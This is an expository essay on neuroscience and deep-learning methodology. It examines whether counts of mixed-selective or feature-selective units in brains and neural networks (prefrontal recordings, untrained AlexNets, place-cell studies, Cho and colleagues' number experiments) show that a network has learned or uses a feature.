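With three variables, four suitably different nonlinear responses are enough for seven dimensions and all 256 sortings. Real populations may need more units because of noise, but evidence from mice suggests the number can be small. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the direction of the reward depended on an exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some cells responded to a single combination of the two cues, and a relatively small number of them accurately encoded the reward direction.

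### The prefrontal recordings

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) applied this argument to real neurons in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task with sequences of objects. The cells responded to varied mixtures of the task's variables, which Rigotti and colleagues call "seemingly disordered".

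Researchers can estimate dimensionality by reversing the reasoning behind the table above. They train a linear classifier on each of many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups. The larger the share of sortings that succeed, the higher the dimensionality must be. Testing the classifiers on held-out trials matters because noise alone moves average responses off any plane. Rigotti and colleagues found that the prefrontal population was high-dimensional, and that this gave readout neurons a much larger repertoire of possible responses than specialised cells would. They attribute the advantage to the diversity of the prefrontal cells' nonlinear mixing.

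They also removed the classical selectivity of single cells, meaning any overall preference for one value of a variable, and could still decode that variable from the population. A population of two units can show how this is possible. Suppose *a* and *b* are each −1 or 1, and one unit's activation is *b* while the other's is *ab*. Averaged over *b*, each unit responds the same to a = 1 as to a = −1, so a count of units selective for *a* would be zero. Yet the product of the two activations is always *a*. A single linear readout can't recover *a* from these two units, because doing so is itself an exclusive-or problem. But the four conditions produce four different pairs of activations, and a linear readout can separate each pair from the other three. A decoder can therefore identify the condition and look up the value of *a*.

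The dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made an error. This is only a correlation between dimensionality and behaviour, since a lapse of attention could independently reduce the dimensionality and cause the error. A fair comparison also needs equal numbers of correct and error trials, because dimensionality is harder to detect with less data.

The results on decoding, dimensionality and its collapse all describe the population. The only single-cell result is that cells mix the variables in varied ways, and none of the results shows that a population with more mixed cells does better. Dimensionality can collapse while the number of mixed cells stays the same. If the product unit in the exclusive-or layer began to respond to (a + b)/2 instead of *ab*, all 101 units would still be mixed, but the readout could no longer solve the task.

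At the other extreme, nearly every unit can show nonlinear mixed selectivity without being trained to. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports simulations of a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Averaged over 30 simulations, 99.9% of its 1,000 units had a significant interaction between two task variables. A count this close to 100% is of little use for comparing networks, because it could hardly be higher in a better network.

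Dimensionality is a better guide than the count to what a linear readout can do, but some ways of measuring it miss what matters. A common measure, the participation ratio, weights each dimension by how much of the population's variance lies along it. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose half of the hundred additive units respond to a + b and the other half to a − b. Their participation ratio is 2. Adding the product unit makes the previously impossible exclusive-or task solvable, but raises the ratio to only about 2.005 because one unit contributes so little of the variance. This may help explain a result in *Passing the Message*, a study of simulated networks arranged in a chain of modules. Effective dimensionality did not correlate with the networks' capacity for nonlinear computation, except in the very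 first modules.

### Separating conditions and generalising across them

High dimensionality can make a linear readout generalize poorly to new conditions. Suppose each of four units responds to just one of the four combinations of *a* and *b*. A linear readout can then sort the conditions in any way. But if a researcher trains it to report *a* using only trials where *b* = 0, training sets the weights only for the two units that are active on those trials. When *b* = 1, the other two units are active instead, and the readout performs at chance because their weights were never trained. With additive units, the direction that signals *a* is the same for both values of *b*, so the readout works for both without retraining.

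*Compositionality of social gaze* applies this reasoning to single cells. Only two of the recorded regions generalised across both gaze content and social state, and the paper hypothesises that linear mixed cells in those regions make this possible.

*The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) studies neurons whose mixed selectivity comes from random connections. Sparseness, or how small a fraction of inputs each neuron responds to, controls the balance between generalization and discrimination. Neurons with high thresholds respond only to particular combinations, so two similar inputs activate different sets of neurons. This helps to tell the inputs apart, but two noisy versions of the same input also activate different sets, even though they should look alike.

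The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* applies the same trade-off to the fruit fly, which has about 2,000 Kenyon cells for encoding smells. If each smell activated a single cell, the fly could encode at most about 2,000 smells and would miss a smell whenever its cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the active cells makes the code more robust and helps the fly recognise a smell it has met before. The most selective units are therefore not best for every purpose, even for encoding as many things as possible.

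A population can do both jobs if it is mostly additive with a small nonlinear part, but noise then limits how well a readout can use that part. For example, if three units have activations *a*, *b* and ε*ab*, where ε sets the strength of the product unit, the readout needs weights of 1, 1 and −2/ε to solve exclusive-or. A weak product unit therefore needs a large weight, which also multiplies its noise. If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the readout is wrong on about 2% of trials when ε = 1 and on 31% when ε = 0.2. In the second case, the readout would do better if it ignored the product unit and got one condition in four wrong. Given enough trials, both product units would count as nonlinear mixed, and both populations have three dimensions, although only the population with ε = 1 is much use for the task.

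### Testing whether the mixing is random

Mixed units might each combine the variables differently, or they might fall into groups that combine them in similar ways. To find out, researchers plot each unit as a point whose coordinates are its regression coefficients. Pure units form clusters along the axes, while random mixing gives a single cloud with no preferred direction. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, recommend looking for clusters only if the points differ significantly from such a cloud.

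In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) designed tests of this kind for neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on more than one sense. One test, PAIRS, measures the angles between each neuron's coefficient vector and those of its nearest neighbours. If neurons fall into groups, these angles are smaller than they would be for randomly chosen directions. Raposo and colleagues concluded that the population had no categories. They also found that its activity varied along different dimensions when the rat was deciding than when it was moving, and they suggested that other areas decode the same neurons differently depending on the animal's current needs.

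Failing to find clusters is weak evidence that there are none if the test had little power to detect them. Kaufman and colleagues warn that this power falls quickly as the number of coding dimensions grows, and recommend a power analysis alongside any such test. An elongated cloud can also look clustered when compared with a round null distribution, so a later version of the test, ePAIRS, allows for an elliptical one.

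Clusters need not correspond to single variables either. Kaufman and colleagues review a study of rat frontal cortex in which neurons fell into clear clusters, yet every task variable could be decoded from every cluster. They also report that position can still be decoded from the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex after all the place cells are discarded, so counting place cells would leave out much of the information about position.

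Random mixing does not guarantee flexibility. If the points scatter evenly over the plane of β₁ and β₂ but β₃ is always zero, the population still cannot solve exclusive-or. Three tight clusters of units that respond to *a*, to *b* and to *ab* give the population every dimension it could have, without random mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* therefore includes the interaction as a third axis, alongside colour and shape. It compares a model in which units scatter randomly in this space with a model of minimal selectivity. The first gives good discrimination and poor generalisation, and the second gives the reverse.

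Ostojic and Fusi explain why the results of tests on single units and tests on the population can differ in this way. In a table of activations with a row for each unit and a column for each condition, clusters and selective units are properties of the rows, while the arrangement of the conditions, which determines what a linear readout can do, is a property of the columns. Rotating the activation space doesn't change that arrangement. For example, rotating two pure units by 45 degrees makes both mixed, so the number of pure units drops from two to zero, but a readout can still learn the same things.

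### Why trained networks mix

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Make Haste Slowly* that mixed units can come to dominate a network during training because they learn the current task faster. A trained network full of mixed units may therefore not have been prepared for many tasks.

Jarvis and colleagues study networks that receive the identity of an object and a context, and must output the object's properties. Some properties are the same in every context, while others apply in only one. Their theory relies on ReLU units either passing their input on unchanged or outputting zero. For any one input, then, the network is a linear network with some units switched off. They look for a small set of on-off patterns, or gates, that makes a gated linear network behave like the ReLU network throughout training, because they can calculate the learning dynamics of linear networks.

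The calculation assumes that the correlations in the data share a common set of component patterns and that the weights line up with those patterns as the network learns. The networks also start from small weights and have more hidden units than they need. The training does not reward or penalise units for being specific to a context.

With three contexts and one hidden layer, the matching gated network has four groups of units. One group is always on, and each of the other three is on in two contexts and off in the third. No units are specific to a single context. With *C* contexts, one group is always on and each of the other *C* groups is on in all but one context.

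The reason is that possible groups of units compete, and those that learn fastest tend to win. A group learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated, as measured by the largest singular value of their correlation matrix. Removing an input feature or an output can lower this value but never raise it, so groups that use all of them tend to win. Jarvis and colleagues first prove that a single hidden layer can gate only by context or by singling out individual inputs, then rule out most of the alternatives. Finally, they simulate the two context-based arrangements that remain. Groups that are on in two contexts learn faster than groups that are on in one, and only the two-context groups match the ReLU network's loss.

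Units in the always-on group are linear mixed by the regression test, because their responses add an effect of the object to an effect of the context. The others are nonlinear mixed, because the object affects them only when their gate is open. But a unit dedicated to a single context would be nonlinear mixed for the same reason. Researchers therefore cannot use a count of nonlinear mixed units to distinguish a network that shares its units across contexts from one that has separate units for each context. They would have to check which contexts switch each unit on.

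Networks can also learn nonlinear solutions that their task does not require. In a simpler experiment, Jarvis and colleagues trained a network on four inputs. The inputs formed an exclusive-or pattern in two dimensions, and a gap of 2Δ in a third dimension separated the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs. A linear boundary can separate the two groups whenever Δ is above zero. But when Δ was below about 0.82, the network learned a nonlinear boundary because it could learn that one faster.

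These results come from small, highly structured tasks, and the approach is informative only when a few gating patterns suffice. With a second hidden layer, the assumption about alignment no longer held reliably and learning varied from run to run, though the networks still shared units across contexts, through gates that were open in two of the three. The theory explains how the units serve the task the network was trained on, but not whether they would help with a new one. A researcher could test this by freezing the hidden layer and fitting readouts for tasks the network has never learned.

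## Selective units in untrained networks and in networks trained for other tasks

A unit can pass a test of selectivity in a network that has learned nothing. Cho and colleagues found a larger share of number-selective units in AlexNet before training than after it. Researchers have also found that networks with random weights can contain units selective for faces, places and the right answer in a decision task. These findings bear on the premise that the count of selective units exceeds what arises without relevant training, and they raise the question of how random weights can produce tuned units.

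### From random weights to tuning curves

Even when researchers control some properties of dot pictures, other properties change in regular ways as the number of dots grows. Suppose the total area of the dots stays at 1,200 pixels, as in one of the control sets that Nasr and colleagues used. A single round dot has an outline about 123 pixels long, while the outlines of sixteen dots add up to 491 pixels, because the total length grows with the square root of the number. A filter whose random weights happen to make it respond to edges will therefore be more active overall when there are more dots, while one that responds to large uniform patches will be less active because the dots shrink.

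A unit in the next layer sums these rising and falling activations using its own random weights, and the sum can peak somewhere inside the range. This requires a nonlinearity, because a weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line, which has no peak inside the range. A ReLU bends the lines by setting negative values to zero.

Take three first-layer units with these activations for a picture of *n* dots, where *n* runs from 1 to 30:

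- c = 10, whatever the number
- u = max(0, n − 10)
- d = max(0, 10 − n)

A unit in the next layer computes max(0, w₁c + w₂u + w₃d). With weights of 1, −1 and −1, its activation is 10 for ten dots, 5 for five or fifteen dots, and zero for twenty or more, so its tuning curve looks like that of a unit made to detect ten dots.

If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, one in eight next-layer units will have this pattern of signs and peak at ten. Another one in eight will have three negative weights and never respond. The other six in eight will respond most strongly, if at all, to either the smallest or the largest number in the test. Random weights therefore produce some units that peak at a middling number, and more that peak at one end of the range.

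Real untrained networks show a similar skew. Nasr and Nieder tested their object-recognition network before training and found that a substantial share of its units were number-selective. The units' preferred numbers clustered near the extremes, and a third of the selective units preferred pictures with no dots. Their average responses also varied more than in the trained network. Neurons recorded in animals cover the middle of the range more evenly. Two networks can therefore have similar counts of number-selective units but quite different tuning.

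*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* looks for emotion-selective units in networks trained on objects. It cites both Nasr and colleagues and Kim and colleagues for evidence that number units can arise from weighted sums of increasing and decreasing activity. The same explanation then applies to a network trained to recognise objects and to an untrained one.

### Number and face units without training

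Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that a randomly initialised network contains number-selective units, and that their responses are enough to distinguish numbers of dots regardless of low-level visual cues. KAIST, the South Korean university where they did the work, says the findings suggest that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of layered feedforward wiring, without learning.

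The result shows that number selectivity doesn't require learning and that a random network is one simple way to produce it. It doesn't show that the number sense of newborn animals arises this way, because genes and spontaneous activity shape an animal's brain before birth, and its wiring at birth is not random.

Some "untrained" networks are made by shuffling the weights of a trained one. In an earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took a trained AlexNet and shuffled the weights of the filters within each convolutional layer. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values. If training has left a layer with many weights near zero and a few very large ones, or with more negative weights than positive ones, the shuffled layer still has these features, whereas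 a layer with freshly drawn weights does not. The shuffled network is therefore the better baseline for testing whether the arrangement of the weights matters, while a freshly initialised network is better for testing whether training matters at all. Kim and colleagues' later result with random initialisation suggests that number units do not depend on anything left over from training.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, also found that face-selective units emerged robustly in randomly initialised networks. These units had many of the characteristics of face-selective neurons in monkeys. They suggest that such selectivity can arise in the brain without visual experience.

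A short calculation makes the existence of these units less surprising. Let μ_F be the average of all the face pictures, pixel by pixel, and μ_O the average of all the other pictures. A filter with weights *w*, before any nonlinearity, responds to faces more than to other pictures by an average of

w · (μ_F − μ_O)

This is zero only if *w* is perpendicular to the difference between the two averages, which practically never happens with random weights. Practically every unit therefore prefers either faces or non-faces to some degree, and about half prefer faces. How many count as face-selective depends on how far the preference must exceed the variation between pictures, and on how uniform the pictures are. If the faces are all centred and upright while the other objects vary in position and outline, random filters can separate them more easily. The calculation covers only one layer and doesn't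 show whether deeper units will resemble those of monkeys, which is the more interesting part of Baek and colleagues' claim.

They also report that the selectivity enables the untrained network to detect faces. But an untrained network has no output that means "face", so the researcher has to add a readout. Fitting the readout's weights to labelled pictures is a kind of training. Good performance by a readout fitted this way shows that the units carry information about faces in a form the readout can easily use, as successful linear decoding does anywhere else.

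### Choice selectivity in randomly connected networks

Number and face units come from feedforward networks responding to pictures. Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, studied selectivity for something that unfolds over time. Experimenters had trained rodents to report whether a train of flashes or clicks was fast or slow, and had found both excitatory and inhibitory cells in the posterior parietal cortex whose activity predicted the animal's choice. Sederberg and Nemenman asked whether random wiring would give the same results without specially wired pools of cells for each choice, which had been the natural explanation.

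Sederberg and Nemenman's network had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units. Each unit had a 20% chance of a connection to any other, and excitation and inhibition balanced on average. On each trial, pulses arrived at random times, at an average of either 8 or 16 per second, and always went to the same randomly chosen excitatory units. They scaled the pulses so that the network's average activity was equal for the two rates, so the rate could not be inferred from overall activity.

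Each unit's score was the probability that its activity on a random fast trial exceeded its activity on a random slow one. A score of 0.5 means no selectivity. A unit counted as selective if its score fell outside the middle 95% of scores obtained with shuffled labels, so about 5% of units would pass by chance. Across 14 random networks, an average of 36% of excitatory units and 35% of inhibitory units passed.

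Most of this selectivity was weak. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.04, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 in the recordings. Linear classifiers that used many units together did much better. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 86% across the networks, close to the 70% to 85% reported for the animals.

Sederberg and Nemenman attribute the selectivity to chance differences in the connections. The connections amplify some patterns of activity more than others, and because each unit's response is nonlinear, the resulting pattern depends on the rate of the pulses. The two researchers tested this idea only by simulation and left a mathematical derivation for later work.

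The random networks even had a structure that looked designed. Units with the same preference had more strongly correlated activity than units with opposite preferences. Inhibitory units connected to excitatory units of the opposite preference 24% of the time, and to those of the same preference 18% of the time. This bias arose by chance. It affected the units' activity, so sorting the units by their selectivity revealed it.

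The network makes no choice, so the simulation uses the correct answer for each trial instead, and the units labeled selective for "choice" are selective for the pulse rate. When the two rates changed to 10 and 20 per second, an average of 22% of all units gained or lost selectivity. Sederberg and Nemenman propose testing the same change in animals. Cells wired into pools for each choice should keep their preferences, while cells that are selective by accident should often change theirs. But a shift would not prove that the wiring is random, because cells that had learned to respond to particular pulse rates would also shift.

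The share of selective units ranged from 14% in one network to 82% in another, though all 14 were built the same way. A single untrained network is therefore a poor baseline. If a trained network of this kind had 50% selective units, comparing it with the lowest of the 14 would suggest that training had more than tripled the share, while comparing it with the highest would suggest that training had cut it by more than a third. Yet 50% is less than one standard deviation above the average. Larger networks may vary less, but researchers would have to test many initialisations to find out.

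### Spatial units in image-recognition networks

Luo and colleagues make the broadest use of untrained networks, arguing that place, head-direction and border cells are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system and unnecessary for spatial cognition. They collected 6,936 pictures in a virtual room, from a 17-by-17 grid of points in a square area.

They fed the pictures to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They tested two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects and one with random weights. The networks processed each picture separately and received no information about the agent's speed, its direction or the order of the views.

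Luo and colleagues then fitted linear decoders to the activations in various layers to predict the agent's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. In the main comparison of networks, they fitted the decoders on 30% of the locations and tested them on the rest. For every network, trained or not, the decoders' errors were much smaller than those from guessing at random or always guessing the centre of the area. Training helped VGG-16, but its untrained version still did well. Luo and colleagues find the untrained vision transformer's result especially striking, because the network lacks convolution's built-in emphasis on neighbouring pixels.

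The test is easier than it may sound. A point inside the grid has eight neighbours, and if 30% of all points are in the training set, there is about a 94% chance that at least one neighbour is too. Views from neighbouring points look much alike, so the decoder mostly has to interpolate within one room. Luo and colleagues expected location to be decodable because views change continuously as the agent moves. Their two baselines don't use the image, so they can't separate what the network contributes from what is already in the image. A decoder fitted directly to the pixels would help to separate the two.

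They also classified the units in VGG-16, using the lenient place criterion and the direction and border scores from a 2018 study of artificial agents by Banino and colleagues. They found many spatial units at every depth. Most units responded to more than one spatial variable, often both place and direction. They report that untrained networks contain spatial units too. Their argument relies more on the existence of these units than on a comparison of their shares before and after training, and the premise about counts would need that comparison.

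Luo and colleagues found no clear relation across layers between the mix of unit types and how well spatial information could be decoded. If the number of place units measured how much a layer represents about location, layers with more of them should give smaller decoding errors. But a network has only a few layers to compare, and they differ in size and in many other ways, so a moderate relation could easily go unnoticed.

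### Removing the spatial units

To test whether the spatial units matter, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they met each criterion. They removed the top-ranked units in growing proportions, fitted new decoders to the remaining units, and compared the errors with those after removing the same number of units at random. They ranked place units in two ways, by response strength and by number of place fields.

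Removing even a large share of the top-ranked units had little effect, about the same as removing units at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders did more damage, and the damage grew with the share removed. Even then, the new decoders could recover spatial information from the remaining units.

This is good evidence that spatial information is spread widely across the units. It is weaker evidence that spatial units are unnecessary, partly because so many units pass the tests. If most units in a layer are somewhat spatially selective, removing the highest-ranked ones leaves many others that carry spatial information.

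Luo and colleagues refit their decoders after removing units, so their procedure measures whether the remaining units carry the same information, not whether anything relied on the removed ones. Suppose two units both carry the agent's position exactly, and a readout uses only the first. Removing the first unit ruins that readout, but a new readout fitted to the second unit performs perfectly, so the procedure would find that the first unit made no difference. Their networks were trained only to output the class of an object, so they have no spatial behaviour that could rely on the removed units.

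### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2024 with an assessment, three reviews and a provisional reply from Luo and colleagues. According to the assessment, the findings are important but the direct evidence for the conclusion is incomplete. All three reviewers found the idea interesting. The second thought the paper's methods supported its claims about cell types but wondered whether its argument was already widely accepted.

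The third reviewer objected most strongly to the standards for tuning. The most convincing spurious cells would be place units that respond to a location whichever way the agent faces, as many hippocampal cells do. Such units were a small minority in the networks, and the examples shown were more weakly tuned than real place cells. The reviewer also judged the place criterion less strict than those commonly used for neural recordings. This objection weakens the claim that the networks contain the same kinds of cells as the brain, but it supports the paper's warning by showing how much the number of "place cells" depends on the criterion.

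Visual confounds are a second problem. The head-direction units responded unevenly across the room, which suggests that they detected particular objects, and the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. In rats, when an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, the preferred directions of all the head-direction cells rotate together, even those of cells that fire when the rat faces away from the landmark. Units that each respond to their own part of the view would not do this. The first reviewer added that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where an image-recognition network would have no visual information.

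The reviewers also questioned what decoding can show. The third reviewer argued that reading a position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and is not spatial cognition. A proper test, in this reviewer's view, would be to have the network navigate and then to damage the tuned units. The reviewer also pointed out that the case for place cells doesn't rest on their tuning alone, since experimenters have changed animals' behaviour by manipulating these cells.

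Luo and colleagues reply that the reviewers misread the purpose of the work. They offer the networks as a null model, a simple system without any spatial purpose, rather than as a model of the brain, so they don't expect the networks to reproduce every finding about the brain. They argue that anyone who claims a special role for a new cell type should first show that such a system does not produce the same cells. The second reviewer also complained that fitting a decoder turns an object-recognition network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues answer that the decoder leaves the network's own weights unchanged and that linear readouts are standard practice in neuroscience.

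Luo and colleagues are clearly right about the decoder, but the reply about the null model is incomplete, as the third reviewer had already explained. A null model has to be compared with data. If 20% of the units in a random network and 20% of hippocampal cells meet the same criterion for place cells, the share of place cells in the hippocampus is not evidence of anything special. If 60% of hippocampal cells meet it, or if those that do are much more sharply tuned than the network's units, the null model does not explain the observation. Luo and colleagues do not make this comparison with recordings, so they have good reason for caution but not for the word "superfluous".

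They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision, vary the room, and test how the units' responses change when the surroundings change. eLife marks the published version as not revised, so it contains none of these experiments.

### How much the training task matters

The second reviewer also asked about grid cells, which the paper leaves out. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and those places form a regular triangular lattice. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) searches for them in two navigation networks and extends the search to a small image classifier, which has four layers of 256 units and no spatial task. The training targets for the navigation networks encode the agent's position as the activity of 256 artificial place cells and 12 head-direction cells. Any spatial selectivity in those two networks may therefore result partly from the targets.

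The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that, across more than 11,000 trained networks, grid-like units appeared only under particular settings. The institute warns that brain-like activity may result from researchers guiding networks towards it. Units that meet a lenient criterion for place cells may be nearly inevitable, but random weights are less likely to produce the regular lattice of a grid cell, which is a much more specific pattern.

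Networks trained on something other than location can also develop spatial units because location is useful for their task. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict its next sensory observation. It starts with no information about location and develops both place and grid units, with the place units appearing first, as they do in young animals. What an animal will see next depends on where it is and how it moves, so information about location helps the network predict, and the task is in effect spatial.

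Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a network without labels on the views of a simulated animal. The network learned features of the views that change as slowly as possible over time, and a final step made the responses sparse. Whether it developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells that respond to a particular view depended only on how the animal moved. If the animal turns its head quickly but moves slowly across the room, its location changes more slowly than its heading, which favours place cells. A count of selective units in such a network therefore reflects how the animal moved during training as well as what the network learned to do.

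Whether training counts as "relevant" is thus partly a judgement about the task, and researchers should make it before they look at the units. A researcher who decides afterwards can explain away any result by calling the task spatial if place units appear and non-spatial if they don't.

### What an untrained baseline rules out

Each baseline tests a different explanation of the count, and passing one leaves others open.

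| Comparison for the trained network | What a higher count supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with shuffled stimulus labels | The units respond to something that differs between the stimuli | Whether training had any part in it |
| Many networks with random weights | Training raised the count | Whether the training had to involve the feature |
| Networks trained equally long on an unrelated task | Training on this task in particular raised the count | Whether the network uses the units |

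If a trained network has no more selective units than networks with random weights, its count is no evidence that it learned the feature. The network may still have learned something, since training could have sharpened the units' tuning or moved the selectivity to other units. Suppose 800 of 10,000 units pass the selectivity test both before and after training. They could be the same 800 units, but if training had reassigned selectivity at random, only about 64 units would be in both sets. Researchers can tell these cases apart by keeping the initial weights and following each unit through training.

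A trained network may rely on its selective units even when it has no more of them than an untrained network. Imagine a layer of 1,000 units with random weights, of which 80 respond to number. A researcher freezes this layer and trains only the output weights to name the number of dots. The count stays at 80 because none of the weights that determine it have changed. But training may have made the output rely on those 80 units for most of its accuracy, since their signals were the most useful ones available when training began. To find out how much the network depends on the 80 units, the researcher would have to remove them without retraining the output weights.

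## Whether the number of selective units predicts performance

If selective units make a network good at a task, networks with more of them should do better at it. Testing this requires comparing many networks, but studies that count units often examine only one or two networks.

### Comparing networks instead of units

Suppose two networks each have a layer of 40,000 units, and 8% of the units are selective for number in the first and 6% in the second. If the units are independent, the gap is about eleven times its standard error, so the first layer almost certainly has a larger share. But in a test of whether share predicts accuracy, each network provides only one data point, its share paired with its accuracy. A straight line fits any two points, so unless the networks are equally accurate, the correlation will be exactly 1 or −1, even if share and accuracy are unrelated. Testing more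 units in these networks would measure the shares more precisely, but there would still be only two data points.

By a standard power calculation, a researcher needs about 29 networks for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the number of selective units and performance at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about 85. These figures assume that the networks are independent, so five sizes of one language model, all trained on the same text, count as fewer than five independent data points.

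The networks also have to differ in how well they do the relevant task. If they all score close to 100%, the count has almost no differences in performance to predict. For a network that has no output for the task, such as an image classifier tested on number, accuracy measures only what a fitted readout can extract.

Size is the most obvious confound, since larger networks have more units of every kind and usually perform better. If size correlates at 0.9 with both the count and accuracy, and the two are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Longer training and general ability can have the same effect. To check for general ability, researchers can test whether the count of number-selective units predicts accuracy on number tasks better than it predicts accuracy on an unrelated task, such as telling dog breeds apart.

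A study can also control for too much. If training improves performance by creating selective units, comparing only networks with equal training will hide part of the effect. A good compromise is to train many networks in the same way from different random starting weights. Such networks can have very different shares of selective units, as Sederberg and Nemenman's random networks did. Comparing layers within one network, as Luo and colleagues did for spatial units, is a weaker substitute.

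### AlexNet before and after training

Cho and colleagues compared 20 untrained AlexNets with 20 trained from matching initial weights to classify photographs. Using 20 networks per group makes each average more reliable, but training changes many things besides the number of selective units, so comparing the averages still can't show whether the count matters for accuracy. The correlation between count and accuracy within each group would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

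The fifth layer has 43,264 units, so the count of number units fell from about 3,330 (7.7%) to about 2,470 (5.7%). Cho and colleagues' selectivity index, which measures how sharply units are tuned, rose from 0.569 to 0.948, while accuracy at picking the picture with more dots barely changed (84.5% to 85.4%).

The lower count reduced accuracy so little partly because, for this comparison, the classifier used 256 selective units from each network, regardless of how many were available. The accuracies therefore show that a sample of 256 selective units is about as informative before training as after it, but not what the other two or three thousand units contribute.

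Untrained networks of other designs do not always compare numbers so well. Cho and colleagues also fitted classifiers to the whole final feature layer of eleven other networks. Training raised accuracy at choosing the larger number from 58.9% to 96.0% in EfficientNet-B0 and from 67.1% to 96.2% in PoolFormer-S24, but lowered it slightly in DenseNet121, from 97.4% to 96.8%. Some of the low scores may come from difficulty fitting the classifier, because Cho and colleagues did not rescale the activations. They report the share of number units only for AlexNet, so readers cannot tell whether the untrained networks that did badly also had few number units.

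Training had its clearest effect on AlexNet in a harder task, which Cho and colleagues adapted from research on children aged three to nine. The classifier must choose which of two pictures of black and white dots has the higher proportion of white dots. For example, a picture with 4 white dots out of 6 has a higher proportion than one with 6 out of 12, but fewer white dots. Younger children do little better than chance when the two cues conflict in this way.

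Training raised accuracy from 49.9% to 60.6% when the cues conflicted, but only from 76.9% to 78.9% when they agreed. The network therefore improved most when the simpler cue gave the wrong answer, even though it had fewer number units after training.

This task is an imperfect test of whether the count predicts performance, because it depends on proportion and the units were selective for total number. A closer match is a version in which the classifier picks the picture with more dots, the totals differ by one, and the proportion favors the other picture. Accuracy on that version rose from 58.4% to 68.1%. Performance again improved while the number of selective units fell, so a higher count is not necessary for better performance. The two could still be correlated across many networks.

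### Angle and overlap

Cho and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the whole layer represents number and proportion. They treated each picture's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. For each number of dots, they averaged the points over all proportions, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages varied most. They did the same for seven levels of proportion. In AlexNet, they kept one direction for number and two for proportion, which together span a plane.

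The principal angle θ is the smallest angle between a direction in one of these subspaces and a direction in the other. If the columns of V_N and V_P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

cos θ = σ_max(V_Nᵀ V_P)

where σ_max is the largest singular value. At 0° the subspaces share a direction, and at 90° they are perpendicular.

In AlexNet, the angle θ between the number direction and the proportion plane was 5.8° before training and 31.6° after it. Removing all variation in the proportion plane leaves a part of the number direction with length sin θ, which is 0.10 before training and 0.52 after it. In the untrained network, removing proportion therefore also removes nearly all of the main number signal.

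Overlap measures how easily one could mistake the responses to one combination of white and black dots for the responses to another. Cho and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the responses for each of 495 combinations and averaged the Bhattacharyya coefficient over all pairs. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, this coefficient is

exp(−d² / 8σ²)

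The overlap is 1 if the curves coincide, 0.61 if their centres are two standard deviations apart, and 0.14 if they are four apart. AlexNet's average overlap fell from 0.282 to 0.083 with training.

The angle rose and the overlap fell in all twelve architectures that Cho and colleagues tested. The rise in angle ranged from 0.7° in UniCL Swin-T to 38.1° in PoolFormer-S24. They had only one network in each condition for ten of the architectures, so the smallest changes could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the agreement across all twelve.

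To see whether these properties matter, they edited the activations of trained networks, changing one property while keeping the other nearly fixed. They then fitted new readouts and measured their accuracy. They also measured damage, meaning how much the error of a readout for one quantity grew when they removed the other quantity's subspace without refitting the readout.

- Changing the angle by up to 15° in either direction hardly affected accuracy, but larger angles reduced the damage.
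- Spreading the responses to each combination further around their average increased the overlap, lowered accuracy and increased the damage.

The results of these interventions follow partly from the definitions. When the angle between two subspaces is larger, removing one takes away less of the other. The second edit uses each test picture's correct label to move the response towards or away from the right average, which necessarily makes the combinations easier or harder to tell apart. The edits show that a readout can be accurate without being independent of the other quantity, but Cho and colleagues measured only their own readouts, so the edits don't establish whether the networks use either quantity.

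They also trained AlexNet on several other kinds of images and tasks. This is closer to the design needed to test unit counts. The table gives accuracy at choosing the higher proportion of white dots.

| Training | Angle | Overlap | Accuracy when cues agree | Accuracy when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Photographs with labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
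| Photographs with shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Photographs with labels, starting with infant-like vision | 51.9° | 0.084 | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| Photographs without labels (SimCLR) | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
| Photographs, predicting their rotation | 32.6° | 0.102 | 74.8% | 52.6% |
| Random noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
| Striped gratings | 35.5° | 0.211 | 70.5% | 65.9% |
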